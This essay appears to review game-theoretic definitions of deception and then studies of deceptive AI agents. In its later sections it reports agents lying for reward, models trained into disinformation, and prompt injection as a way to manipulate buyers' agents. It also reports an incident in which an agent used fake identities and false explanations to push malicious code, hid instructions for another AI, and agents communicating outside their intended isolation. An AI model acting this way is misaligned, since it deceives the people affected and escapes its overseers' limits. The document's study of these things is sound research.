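Fallis and Lewis disagree. If a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing, the probabilities for the other two rise from 1/3 to 1/2, as in the vague code. One of those two cups is also empty, but you have clearly learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore propose that a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. By this test, the vague signal is not misleading, but the "terrestrial" signal from an amphibious female in the muddled code is, because it lowers the probability of her true type from 1/3 to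 2/9 and raises that of a false type to 7/9.

The repair also affects a dispute with Immanuel Kant, who held that if everyone lied whenever it was to their advantage, lying would defeat itself. Skyrms thought he had found a counterexample, a version of this game in which every signal deceives the receiver. Fallis argued in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that those signals merely leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been, which would make them no more deceptive than the empty cup.

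Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward conclusion that a predator copying the fireflies' mating signal can be sneaky but not deceptive. Once males have adapted to predators that all copy the signal, it only rules out the possibility that nobody is there. This conclusion depends on every predator copying the signal. If only half of Davis's predators do, standard measures of accuracy give conflicting results when a predator flashes. One uses only the probability of the true state, which rises from 0.17 to 0.20. Another, the Brier rule, adds up the squared errors for all three possibilities, and this total worsens from 1.06 to 1.28. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the measures, because their own examples give the same result on all of them.

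They keep Skyrms's requirement that the sender benefit, since otherwise any accidental misunderstanding would count as deception. But they drop the requirement that the receiver lose, because people tell white lies for the hearer's good, and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender uses the signal. Skyrms didn't think much depended on this second requirement.

They also reject Skyrms's way of measuring the benefit, which compares the sender's payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In another of their games, amphibious females share a signal with aquatic ones and earn 2, but could earn 5 by passing as terrestrial, or 10 if males knew what they were. By Skyrms's comparison, passing as terrestrial can't be deception, because 5 is less than 10. But 5 is more than 2, so the false signal will spread. When two-sevenths of amphibious females use it, males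 who receive it are in the same position as in the muddled code. Once all amphibious females use it, it means "terrestrial or amphibious" and misleads nobody, so the deception is a temporary stage between two honest codes.

Two other proposals start from the idea that deceivers depend on honest signallers. Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished uses of a signal that help sustain it from uses that would undermine it if they became more common, and counted only the second kind as deceptive. Gregory McWhirter looked for senders who benefit by using a signal differently from the rest of their population.

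Fallis and Lewis use the muddled code as a counterexample to both proposals. If amphibious females always sent the "terrestrial" signal, males would still choose the beach, so this false use doesn't undermine the code. If they sent their own signal more than eight-ninths of the time, males would switch to the water, so the true use does undermine it. And if all females follow the code, none of them departs from common practice. The two proposals describe how some lies threaten a convention, but they don't cover lies that have become part of one.

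### Lies, deception and damage

Sobel distinguishes between lying, deception and damage, which everyday talk about dishonesty often mixes together. His definition of a lie is the one used so far. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. It is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

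To make "further from the truth" exact, Sobel asks whether the beliefs after the message are a mixture of the beliefs after some other message and beliefs that rule out the truth altogether. The other message must leave the truth possible. For an amphibious female who sends the "terrestrial" signal in the muddled code, with probabilities in the order terrestrial, amphibious, aquatic:

(7/9, 2/9, 0) = 2/7 × (2/9, 7/9, 0) + 5/7 × (1, 0, 0)

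The second set of figures gives the male's beliefs after the "amphibious" signal, and under the last set he would be certain that she is terrestrial. The false signal is therefore deceptive. In the vague code, her only other signal would convince him that she is aquatic, which is worse, so she doesn't deceive him.

| Definition | Amphibious female in the vague code | Amphibious female who signals "terrestrial" in the muddled code |
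|---|---|---|
| Skyrms: deception | Yes | Yes |
| Fallis and Lewis: deception | No | Yes |
| Sobel: lie | No | Yes |
| Sobel: deception | No | Yes |
| Sobel: damage | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, if the female had passed as aquatic, the male would have taken her to the water and got 10 instead of 8, so either signal damages him. Only a lie would have given him his best result. Truthful messages can also do damage in the militia game. A sexton who sees a force of 0.35 truthfully says "large", and Revere calls out 0.65. If the sexton had falsely said "small", Revere would have called out 0.15, which is closer to the actual force.

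Lies need not deceive. When investors know exactly how much an analyst exaggerates, her report is false but leaves them with the right estimate.

A speaker can also deceive without lying. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a game in which a sender sees a coin toss and gains only if the receiver guesses wrong. If the receiver disbelieves every report, the sender can deceive him by telling the truth. An incomplete truth can have a similar effect on a trusting receiver. Suppose a product is equally likely to rate 1, 2 or 3, and the seller, who knows it rates 2, says "at least 2." The buyer's probability for 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but it would have risen to 1 if the seller had said "exactly 2." Sobel calls this deceptive because the seller could have told the whole truth. Fallis and Lewis instead compare the buyer's new beliefs with his old ones and find an improvement.

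Sobel rejected the receiver's earlier beliefs as the standard for deception because they would make every message deceptive in some situations outside equilibrium, and he thinks a sender should always be able to avoid deceiving. By his standard, whether the fully imitating firefly deceives depends on what else she can do. If her only alternative is to stay dark, her flash is not deceptive, because the prey would conclude from darkness that nothing was there. If she can also give a flash that the prey would recognise as a predator's, her mating flash is deceptive, however well the prey have adapted to it.

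Lying and deception can both persist in equilibrium. In the earlier example, a bad builder who sends the good builders' signal raises the receiver's estimate of the probability that she is good from 30 to 50 percent, whereas staying silent would have revealed that she is bad. Sobel calls this a bluff, a deceptive act that the sender wouldn't choose if the receiver knew the truth.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani take the opposite view in their work on exaggeration. As Sobel reports it, they regard a belief as false only if it conflicts with the receiver's prior information and the senders' actual strategies. By that definition, nobody in the builders' market has a false belief, and there is no deception in equilibrium. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a receiver's rule for forming beliefs or the beliefs he has on one occasion. Revere's rule may be perfect, so that he couldn't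 improve it by thinking harder, but on a particular night the bribed sexton can still make a sea attack look likely when the troops are coming by land.

### Whether a fair bargain can involve deception

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, defends the senders in Skyrms's game. He treats sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel that turns states into acts, though they care about different errors. With the vague code, females average a payoff of 10 and males 8.67. If males knew every female's type, the averages would be 4.67 and 10. A compromise halfway between these gives females 7.33 and males 9.33. Under it, terrestrial females mate on the beach 70 percent of the time and otherwise on dry land, amphibious females mate on the beach 30 percent of the time and otherwise in the water, and aquatic females always mate in the water.

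They can achieve this if females have a signal for each place and males go where the signal indicates. A "beach" signal then comes from a terrestrial female with probability 0.7 and from an amphibious one with probability 0.3. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability of her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30. She gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10, so she counts as a deceiver under Skyrms's definition. Martínez calculates that the signal also misleads by the three standard measures of accuracy that Fallis and Lewis discuss. Yet the signal is part of an arrangement he designed to treat both sides equally.

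Martínez accepts that such signals may count as deceptive, but he denies that they must be manipulative. He also points out that receivers can manipulate senders. In another equilibrium of the same game, males never go to the beach, so females settle for an average of 4.67. He argues that if the vague code is manipulation by females, this equilibrium is manipulation by males.

The same compromise can work without misleading signals. If females revealed their types exactly, and males chose the beach 70 percent of the time for terrestrial females and 30 percent for amphibious ones, everyone would get the same average payoffs as before. This supports Martínez's claim that misleading signals need not be exploitative.

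Neither version is stable, and Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium of the game produces this compromise. In the first, a terrestrial female would gain by always signalling "beach". In the second, a male who knew that a female was amphibious would gain by always choosing the water. Each version requires someone to keep a bargain that they would gain by breaking, so Martínez's example fits a team that can make binding agreements better than it fits strangers and rivals, among whom deception is usually a worry.

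In *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, Davis replies with the example of a public health agency that advises people against buying face masks during a shortage, because panic buying would leave too few for doctors. Anyone who takes the advice as information about how to avoid disease will think it dishonest. On Martínez's account, the agency is simply managing how people's actions depend on the state of the world. Davis accepts that agents with different interests will draw the boundaries of their signals differently, but still wants to distinguish signals designed to reflect the world from those designed to control other people's decisions.

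Two commenters objected to what the model leaves out. One replied that the agency would lose credibility and have less influence the next time it gave advice. The other argued that deception stands out by contrast with how other senders behave. If most people use words in a way that helps those who take them literally, the few who use them to steer others are parasites on that practice. Their hearers must put up with being wrong, trust everyone less or work to identify the deceivers. Martínez's example has no such majority, because every female follows the same plan.

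### What a definition without intentions gains and loses

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief. Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis replace the intention with a benefit to the sender, which lets them include fireflies and even bacteria. They also replace the false belief with a shift in probabilities, so they can include a poker player whose large bet creates just enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

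But benefit is an imperfect substitute for intention. Fallis and Lewis concede that their framework may miss people who deceive others without gaining anything. It can also count people as deceivers when they don't intend to deceive. For example, a salesman who sincerely overrates his product may keep his job because his enthusiasm sells it. His claims mislead customers, and the benefit to him explains why he keeps making them. He is therefore a deceiver by Fallis and Lewis's definition, even though he isn't lying, because he believes what he says.

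A sender's intentions also help predict what he will do next. If customers learn to discount the salesman's praise, he may never notice, but a swindler will look for another way to mislead them. A definition based only on the current effects of signals does not distinguish between the two.

The definitions also require an observer to find out different things.

| Definition | What an observer must find out |
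|---|---|
| Traditional deception | What the sender intended and what the receiver came to believe |
| Skyrms: deception | The receiver's probabilities before and after the signal, and what both parties would have got if he had known the truth |
| Fallis and Lewis: deception | The same probabilities, how to measure their accuracy, and whether the sender's benefit keeps the signal in use |
| Sobel: lie | The message's accepted meaning and what the sender believed |
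| Sobel: deception | What the sender expected the receiver to believe after each message she could have sent |
| Sobel: damage | How the receiver would have acted after each message, and how well each act would have turned out |

Engineers who study computer security often use a simpler test. Pawlick and colleagues call a message deceptive whenever it doesn't match the sender's type, so an observer only has to compare the message with the truth. This test is close to Sobel's definition of a lie and doesn't depend on whether the receiver believed the message. *Deception by Design* (2015) associates deceptive behaviour with equilibria in which all types of sender use the same message. Sobel finds no deception in such an equilibrium if the receiver would learn nothing from any other message either.

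To use Sobel's definition, an observer must know what the receiver would have believed after a message the sender did not send. Experiments can come close to measuring this. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a receiver did best by answering with the probability he assigned to the state being 1, so comparing answers after different reports would show how far a false report had moved him. Field observations are harder to interpret. A capuchin that runs from a false alarm may have little confidence in the call and still do best to run, so an observer cannot tell from its flight how far the call misled it.

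## What AI agents do when lying pays, and whether other agents believe them

AI agents are easier to study than capuchins because a researcher can record what an agent knew, what message it sent and what the receiver did next, and can often ask the receiver what it believed before and after the message. The results depend on where the agents got their signals. Some agents start with meaningless symbols and learn to use them through reinforcement learning, which is training that makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Only those rewards can give the symbols a meaning or preserve it. Language-model agents, which are built on large language models, start with human language instead. Because their words already have meanings, these agents can lie from the first round, and agents that have never dealt with them can believe them.

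### Agents that invent their own signals

Early experiments suggested that self-interested agents don't learn to talk to each other. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. The pool held up to five of each, and each agent had its own private value for each type of item, from 0 to 10. The agents took turns proposing what to keep for themselves until one accepted the other's proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

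In some versions, each agent saw the other's proposals, and a proposal became binding once the other agent accepted it. In other versions, the proposals stayed hidden, and the agents could exchange only non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. The researchers rewarded self-interested agents for their own share and "prosocial" agents for the pair's total. The table gives the average total as a fraction of the highest possible.

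| What each agent saw from the other | Self-interested agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals and symbols | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The self-interested agents did no better with symbols than without them. One of the two, at random, took everything, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. They were babbling, in the sense used for the lantern game. If a symbol had come to mean "I value cherries highly", an agent would have had a reason to send it whatever its real values were, so the symbol could not have kept that meaning.

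Visible proposals let the same kind of agent bargain. In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, and agent A opened by demanding four strawberries. By the fourth turn, agent B was asking for only four peppers and one cherry. That division was worth 37 to A and 35 to B, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

Prosocial agents did learn to use the symbols. In one of their games, A valued a pepper at 1, a cherry at 7 and a strawberry at 9, while B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. The pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The total value would have been 48 if A had taken everything and 38 if B had. By the third turn, A was asking only for the cherries, which left the rest to B and gave the highest possible total of 73. But prosocial agents reached 95 percent of the maximum without communicating, so the symbols could improve their results only slightly.

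Cao and colleagues saw their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also suspected that the set-up caused part of the failure, because their self-interested agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a partner whose symbols had misled them. In another experiment, agents dealt with a community of partners, some more prosocial than others, and knowing which partner they faced helped them negotiate. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, describes a similar failure of cheap talk among self-interested agents in games where each does best by exploiting the others.

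Noukhovitch and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), found that a sender and a receiver trained with standard learning algorithms learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted. They varied the conflict by setting the two agents' ideal outcomes a fixed angle apart, from 0° (complete agreement) to 180° (complete opposition). The messages carried less information as the angle grew, and almost none from 120° upwards.

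Simple arithmetic helps explain this pattern. Suppose each party's loss is the angle between the receiver's act and that party's ideal. A receiver that hears nothing will be 90° away from both ideals on average. A receiver that learns everything will match its own ideal, so the sender will lose the angle between the two ideals. The sender therefore prefers telling everything to telling nothing as long as that angle is below 90°. At 120°, telling everything would raise the sender's average loss from 90° to 120°.

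Noukhovitch and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce the earlier results for arbitrary symbols in the negotiation game, so only one implementation supports those results.

### Learned signals that never settle

Agents may also communicate without settling on a code. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studied a sender that used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice. The sender reliably settled on highly informative messages when its goals matched the receiver's. A biased sender never settled on any of the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's model, but its changing messages remained informative.

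The researchers call the biased sender's movements "escalator" cycles, which resemble the sexton's growing exaggerations in the militia game. A receiver that keeps up with the sender can continue to learn from its messages even as their meaning changes.

The receiver kept up in this study because the researchers assumed that it adapted faster than the sender. They conjecture that with a slow receiver, the sender would adjust to behaviour that had already changed, send more and more extreme messages and perhaps end up babbling. Their conclusion that learning algorithms protect digital platforms against very uninformative communication therefore doesn't extend to platforms whose users are slow to adapt. Slow receivers helped signalling in Brusse and Bruner's simulations, where senders had no reason to mislead anyone, but a biased sender can exploit the old code until the receiver adapts.

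Engineers who build communicating agents often train them and then see whether a useful code appears. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that game theory already answers many of the questions they try to settle this way. For example, when the agents' interests conflict, a useless channel may be an equilibrium, and longer training won't necessarily fix it. The paper also describes a common test called positive signalling, which measures how much information the messages carry about the state, but not whether other agents use that information.

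### One liar in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when listeners can't adapt and then when they can. They trained six simulated robots to cover a grid. Each robot earned a reward for entering a cell no robot had covered yet. It could see only its surroundings but could send nearby robots a message, a list of numbers, about what it had seen and covered.

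After the team had learned to cooperate, the researchers replaced one robot with an agent that cared only about its own reward. Training gave this agent credit when other robots' moves benefited it, so it could learn to influence them through its messages, but nobody told it to lie. Of two other tasks, one had the robots cover only one side of a grid, and the other had 16 robots travel to assigned goals without blocking one another. The table gives the average reward per agent.

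| Task | Agent | Self-interested agent can't send messages | It sends messages and the team can't adapt | It sends messages and the team has retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid | Team member | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Covering one side of a grid | Team member | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching assigned goals | Team member | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
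| | Self-interested | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

When the team could not adapt, sending messages more than doubled the self-interested agent's reward in every task. To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second program to reconstruct what a cooperative robot had seen from the message it sent. When they applied this program to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced false maps of what the agent had covered. The false messages changed the other robots' actions and also made their own estimates of the covered area wrong.

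Lying increased the self-interested agent's reward only because the agents were competing for the same cells. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put that agent in a separate area, sending messages made no difference to its reward. In the task of covering one side of a grid, the six agents' combined reward was about 265 in all three versions, so the liar gained what the others lost. Its success therefore depended on the other agents continuing to rely on messages that harmed them.

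Once the other robots could learn again, the messages no longer misled them, and the liar earned less than when it couldn't send any. The team members still seem to have communicated usefully with each other. In the one-sided task, retrained team members averaged 50.8, close to the 52.9 of a wholly cooperative team that communicated and well above the 38.9 of one that didn't.

There was only one round of adaptation, and the team adapted last. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work. A liar that could retrain might find a new way to mislead the team, as the bribed sextons did whenever Revere changed his reading of the lanterns.

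### Language models that bargain and promise

Language-model agents already share a language, so free messages can help them even when they compete. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared pairs of these agents that could talk before claiming shares of a limited supply with pairs that couldn't. A round failed if a pair's combined claims exceeded the supply.

| | Without messages | With messages |
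|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency when goals competed | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Rounds within the supply when goals competed | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Rounds reaching the highest joint result when goals competed | 7.5% | 33.0% |
| Rounds reaching the highest joint result when goals were more compatible | 39.7% | 70.2% |

Unlike these negotiators, the self-interested agents of 2018 gained nothing from their symbols. But the negotiators also had a strong common interest in not overdrawing the supply. Suppose two agents lose everything if their claims add up to more than 10. If A announces that it will take 6 and B believes it, B does best to take 4, and A then does best to take 6 as announced, so A can claim the larger share without lying. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the agents believed rivals who had a reason to lie. The comparison is also uneven, because the pairs without messages were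 always two copies of the same model and played only four games in each condition.

Agents can also lie in conversations that benefit the group. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) let language-model agents declare what they intended to do in a game about using a resource sustainably. The declarations improved sustainability overall, because agents could anticipate one another, but some agents also used them to manipulate their neighbours. The agents kept communicating despite the lies. They almost never backstabbed, which the researchers considered the worst kind of lie. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to fear retaliation from their training data, but did not test this.

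A broken promise is harder to classify than a false report. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tested 18 models on two-player games in which each player chooses between two actions and one player can send a free message beforehand. In one outcome, one player gets 20 points and the other gets none. The researchers counted how often a model's action differed from its message, and called a mismatch deceptive only if it served the model's own interests. Because a model might contradict itself by accident, they also changed the set-up in two ways to see whether mismatches became more common when the model benefited from them. In a third variation, they told the models not to deceive.

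*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily broke public promises when they gained by it, and that group size made little difference. Most of the models gave no sign of noticing that they were breaking a promise. A model that intends to cooperate when it promises to is not lying as defined here, even if it then defects. Its written reasoning would show no plan to deceive, but a partner that relied on the promise is as badly off as if the model had lied.

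Language models may also be more honest than their payoffs warrant, if training has given them a habit of honesty that resembles a person's fixed aversion to lying. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests whether instruction-tuned models reveal more than the theory of biased senders predicts, as people often do in the laboratory. In its single task, the models advise a receiver whose preferences differ from their own, in any words they like. The paper cites some evidence that training matters, from work by Condorelli and colleagues (2024) in which reinforcement-learning senders became less informative as their bias grew.

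### Competition for customers, votes and attention

That restraint looks weak when models compete to persuade. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GPT, Grok and Gemini families wrote competing bids. The deception rate exceeded 84 percent even without permission to deceive. Explicit permission made the bids more dishonest but no more successful. The measured density of deception in GPT-5's bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but win rates stayed below 12 percent.

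The researchers infer that the models wrongly treated more fabrications as more persuasive. The result doesn't show whether the judges had learned to discount fabrications, since they may have seen through the extra claims or found them irrelevant. When almost every bidder inflates its claims, a judge may also compare the bids with one another without taking any of them literally, much as investors can correct for a bias that all analysts share. These figures come from models that had not yet learned from earlier bids. The study, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", also traces how repeated competition strengthens deception.

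El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to do better with simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful, but they also made more false claims.

| Audience | Gain from training | Change in dishonest content |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
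| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The training rewarded whatever won the audience over, and it evidently had a stronger effect than the instruction in the prompt.

The percentages measure growth, so an audience can't judge from them alone how much to believe. If 1 percent of posts contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6 percent would bring the share to about 3 percent. If 10 percent did, the share would reach about 29 percent. A receiver in Revere's position, who tolerates up to 20 percent false signals, should keep listening in the first case and stop in the second.

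El and Zou's results show that success in winning over an audience rose along with misleading claims, but not that the false claims caused that success. The same training could have made the messages livelier or better suited to their readers. An audience that later learned which claims were false might have responded differently, as the retrained robots did. Competition for approval is most likely to reward lying when the audience decides before learning the truth and learns it late or never.

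### Games with hidden roles

Researchers often study deception with party games such as *Among Us*, in which a few players have a secret reason to lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a text version of the game. Most players are Crewmates, who complete tasks around a map, and the rest are Impostors, who try to kill Crewmates without getting caught. The players act privately, then meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates need accurate information to identify the Impostors, who survive only if the others are wrong about them.

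Models lie in this game mainly when their role rewards it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collected statements from meetings among seven models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Another model judged each statement against what the player knew, and only statements on which two rounds of judging agreed were kept. Crewmates lied so rarely that all 1,616 examples of their lies had to come from replays in which the model was told to assert a particular falsehood.

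Either incentives or role-play could explain this pattern. A model assigned the role of Impostor has an incentive to deceive and is also expected to, while neither is true of a Crewmate. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by secretly rewarding a Crewmate for a wrong vote without suggesting that it deceive anyone. The bidding and sustainability studies are more informative here because their agents lied without being assigned the role of a liar.

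Impostors also mislead without stating falsehoods. In an earlier study of *Among Us*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found that equivocation was much more common than outright lying, according to *Lies We Can See* (2026), which moves the game into a three-dimensional world where agents can deceive by their movements as well as their words. For example, an Impostor that has just killed someone in the engine room might say, "I was moving around that side of the map and didn't see anyone suspicious." A count of lies would miss this statement because every word of it could be true, and *Telling FIBS* excludes such statements by design. The rate of lying in these games is therefore a poor estimate of how much agents mislead one another.

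More capable models may lie more convincingly. *Lies We Can See* describes a 2023 study by O'Gara in which models played a murder game called *Hoodwinked*. Stronger models deceived others more successfully, mostly because they argued more persuasively, since their other actions differed little. *The Traitors* (2025), which simulates a game in which hidden traitors work against a group, suggests that models may improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. If so, a group of equally capable agents would become easier to mislead as all of them improved. However, O'Gara's models are now several generations old, and newer models may also be better at detecting lies.

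### Whether language models discount a doubtful source

A listener in one of these games has to combine what a message says with how far it trusts the sender. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Bob is a werewolf, and then Alice accuses him. If Alice is honest, she is three times as likely to accuse Bob when he is a werewolf (60 percent) as when he isn't (20 percent). If she is a werewolf herself, these figures are reversed, because she protects her own side. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

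| Probability that Alice is honest | Probability that Bob is a werewolf, after she accuses him |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% |

The same accusation against Bob should raise the listener's suspicion of him, leave it unchanged or lower it somewhat, depending on who makes it. A listener that considers only the accusation would become more suspicious every time.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) examined how models handle this in *Werewolf*, another game with hidden roles. The researchers picked out accusations from games between language models and measured how each one changed other agents' beliefs. They concluded that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still can't reliably combine the content of an accusation with trust in the accuser. They tested models with up to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may do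 better. Measuring beliefs improves on counting wins, because a player can lose a vote after persuading most of the other players.

People make similar mistakes. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes that human receivers sometimes trust a message too much even though they know what the sender stands to gain. In other experiments, receivers gave messages too little weight because they disliked risk or distrusted everyone. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have inherited both mistakes.

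Too much trust and too much distrust are both harmful, so a good test must measure each. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) describes a simulation set in New York in which "red" agents try to steer "blue" agents towards billboards, while blue agents suggest safe places to one another. It defines gullibility as the share of red suggestions that blue agents follow immediately, and over-refusal as the share of helpful blue suggestions that they don't follow. An agent that obeys everyone scores 100 percent for gullibility and 0 for over-refusal, while one that ignores everyone scores the reverse. Neither distinguishes between red and blue agents. An agent that followed 20 percent of red suggestions and 80 percent of blue ones would be taking the source into account, as it should. These measures record where an agent goes rather than what it believes, so they share a weakness with the field studies of capuchins.

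Some deceptive messages can work without being believed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses, tests three ways for a seller to manipulate a buyer's agent: fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction from its user. A buyer's agent can doubt fake credentials, as it can any ordinary false signal, but it obeys an injected instruction without assessing whether it is true. In Lewis's game, a message can change what the receiver believes about the state. An injection instead changes what the receiver is trying to do, and knowing how many sellers lie doesn't protect against it. The researchers run the tests in markets with high and low competition, which could show whether honest rivals make a buyer's agent harder to manipulate.

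### False identities on a software project

In July 2026, language-model agents tried to deceive people outside any game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a task in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent studied the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, and created fake online identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

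The agent used deception to finish its task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it had mistakenly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of its target. The developer's email address used an internet domain that the agent had also come across in its test environment.

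Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malicious code. The agent then altered the code and said the harmful part was an accidental leftover from private testing. It also used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it useful. Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it and confirmed that it was malicious.

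The second account could sway him because two people who agree are normally better evidence than one. Suppose a reader thinks a change is as likely to be safe as malicious, and that an independent reviewer is twice as likely to recommend a safe change as a malicious one. One recommendation raises the probability that the change is safe from 50 to 67 percent, and a second independent one raises it to 80 percent. If the submitter can create any number of reviewers, their recommendations are no evidence that the change is safe. The agent also considered taking a new identity after Demir exposed it, as the woman in Friedman and Resnick's example did when she moved on to new support groups.

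AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count includes everything the agents did outside the task, deceptive or not. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so the figures don't measure how often such models lie.

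The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet, turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. That matters for predicting what such agents will do elsewhere, but the maintainer had to decide about real code either way.

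As evidence about deception, the incident has some features that the games lack. The agent used a recent model, wasn't assigned the role of a liar, and addressed people who didn't know they were in an experiment. AISI says it had not seen a model target real people with this kind of manipulation before. It found no evidence of actual harm but considered several cases close to harmful, because the outcome depended on somebody being vigilant.

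The agent also addressed other AI systems. It hid instructions in a public comment on another of the developer's projects, hoping his AI coding assistant would obey them, but Demir found these too. In another message, it offered to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found the message and used the accounts and files. They shared the sender's goal and had no reason to suspect a trick, so this message worked as Lewis's lanterns did, while the messages meant to deceive the maintainer failed.

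## Which safeguards could keep messages between AI agents believable

When Mythos 5 sent a maintainer malicious code, which the maintainer turned down, it could invent a new reviewer whenever it needed one. People usually know roughly who they are dealing with, often find out later whether that person lied, and can punish them if they did. AI agents come with none of these protections, so researchers and developers have proposed ways to supply them.

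Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared rules outside the agents. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, and compare training an agent to behave well with driving lessons.

### Which sender a record describes

A sender's good record is evidence about its next message only if the sender is still the same. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can quickly change any of these while keeping the agent's name. The operator can also run a thousand copies with different instructions, only some of which have a reason to lie. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is the model as it runs for one user, with its own history and tools.

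Suppose 98 percent of past messages under a certain name were true, compared with 70 percent of messages from unknown senders. A receiver thinks there is a probability *s* that the agent now using the name still behaves like the one that earned the record, and otherwise treats it as an unknown sender. The receiver should then expect a share of 0.98*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*) of the agent's messages to be true. If it can tolerate 20 percent false messages, it should listen only if *s* is at least 0.36. A perfect record would lower this threshold only to 0.33, because the receiver's main doubt is whether the current sender still behaves like the one that earned the record.

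Chan and colleagues describe two safeguards. An agent ID is a unique identifier for an instance of an agent, which cryptography protects against forgery. It could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates. Identity binding verifies who a person or company is and ties that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate connects a car to its owner. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal claim, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible.

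Reputation works better with identity binding, which ties an agent's ID to its operator, than with an ID alone. Without binding, an operator who can create IDs freely can discard one that has a bad reputation. Binding also helps in an agent's last exchange, because the operator usually still has trust to lose even when the agent doesn't. It also lets a reader count twenty reviewers as one if they turn out to have the same operator.

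Both remedies have drawbacks. Attackers can steal IDs or use them to single out valuable targets, and losing anonymity may discourage whistleblowers. A more basic problem is that an ID kept through every update may carry the record of an agent that no longer exists, while a new ID after each update makes honest agents newcomers who are disbelieved all over again. Chan and colleagues present their proposals as directions for research, so how well they would work is still unknown.

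### What a signature or a certificate proves

Some agents have already needed proof of identity. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anyone on the agents' message board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action.

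The agents then began signing important messages. The sender creates two linked keys, publishes one under its name and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages.

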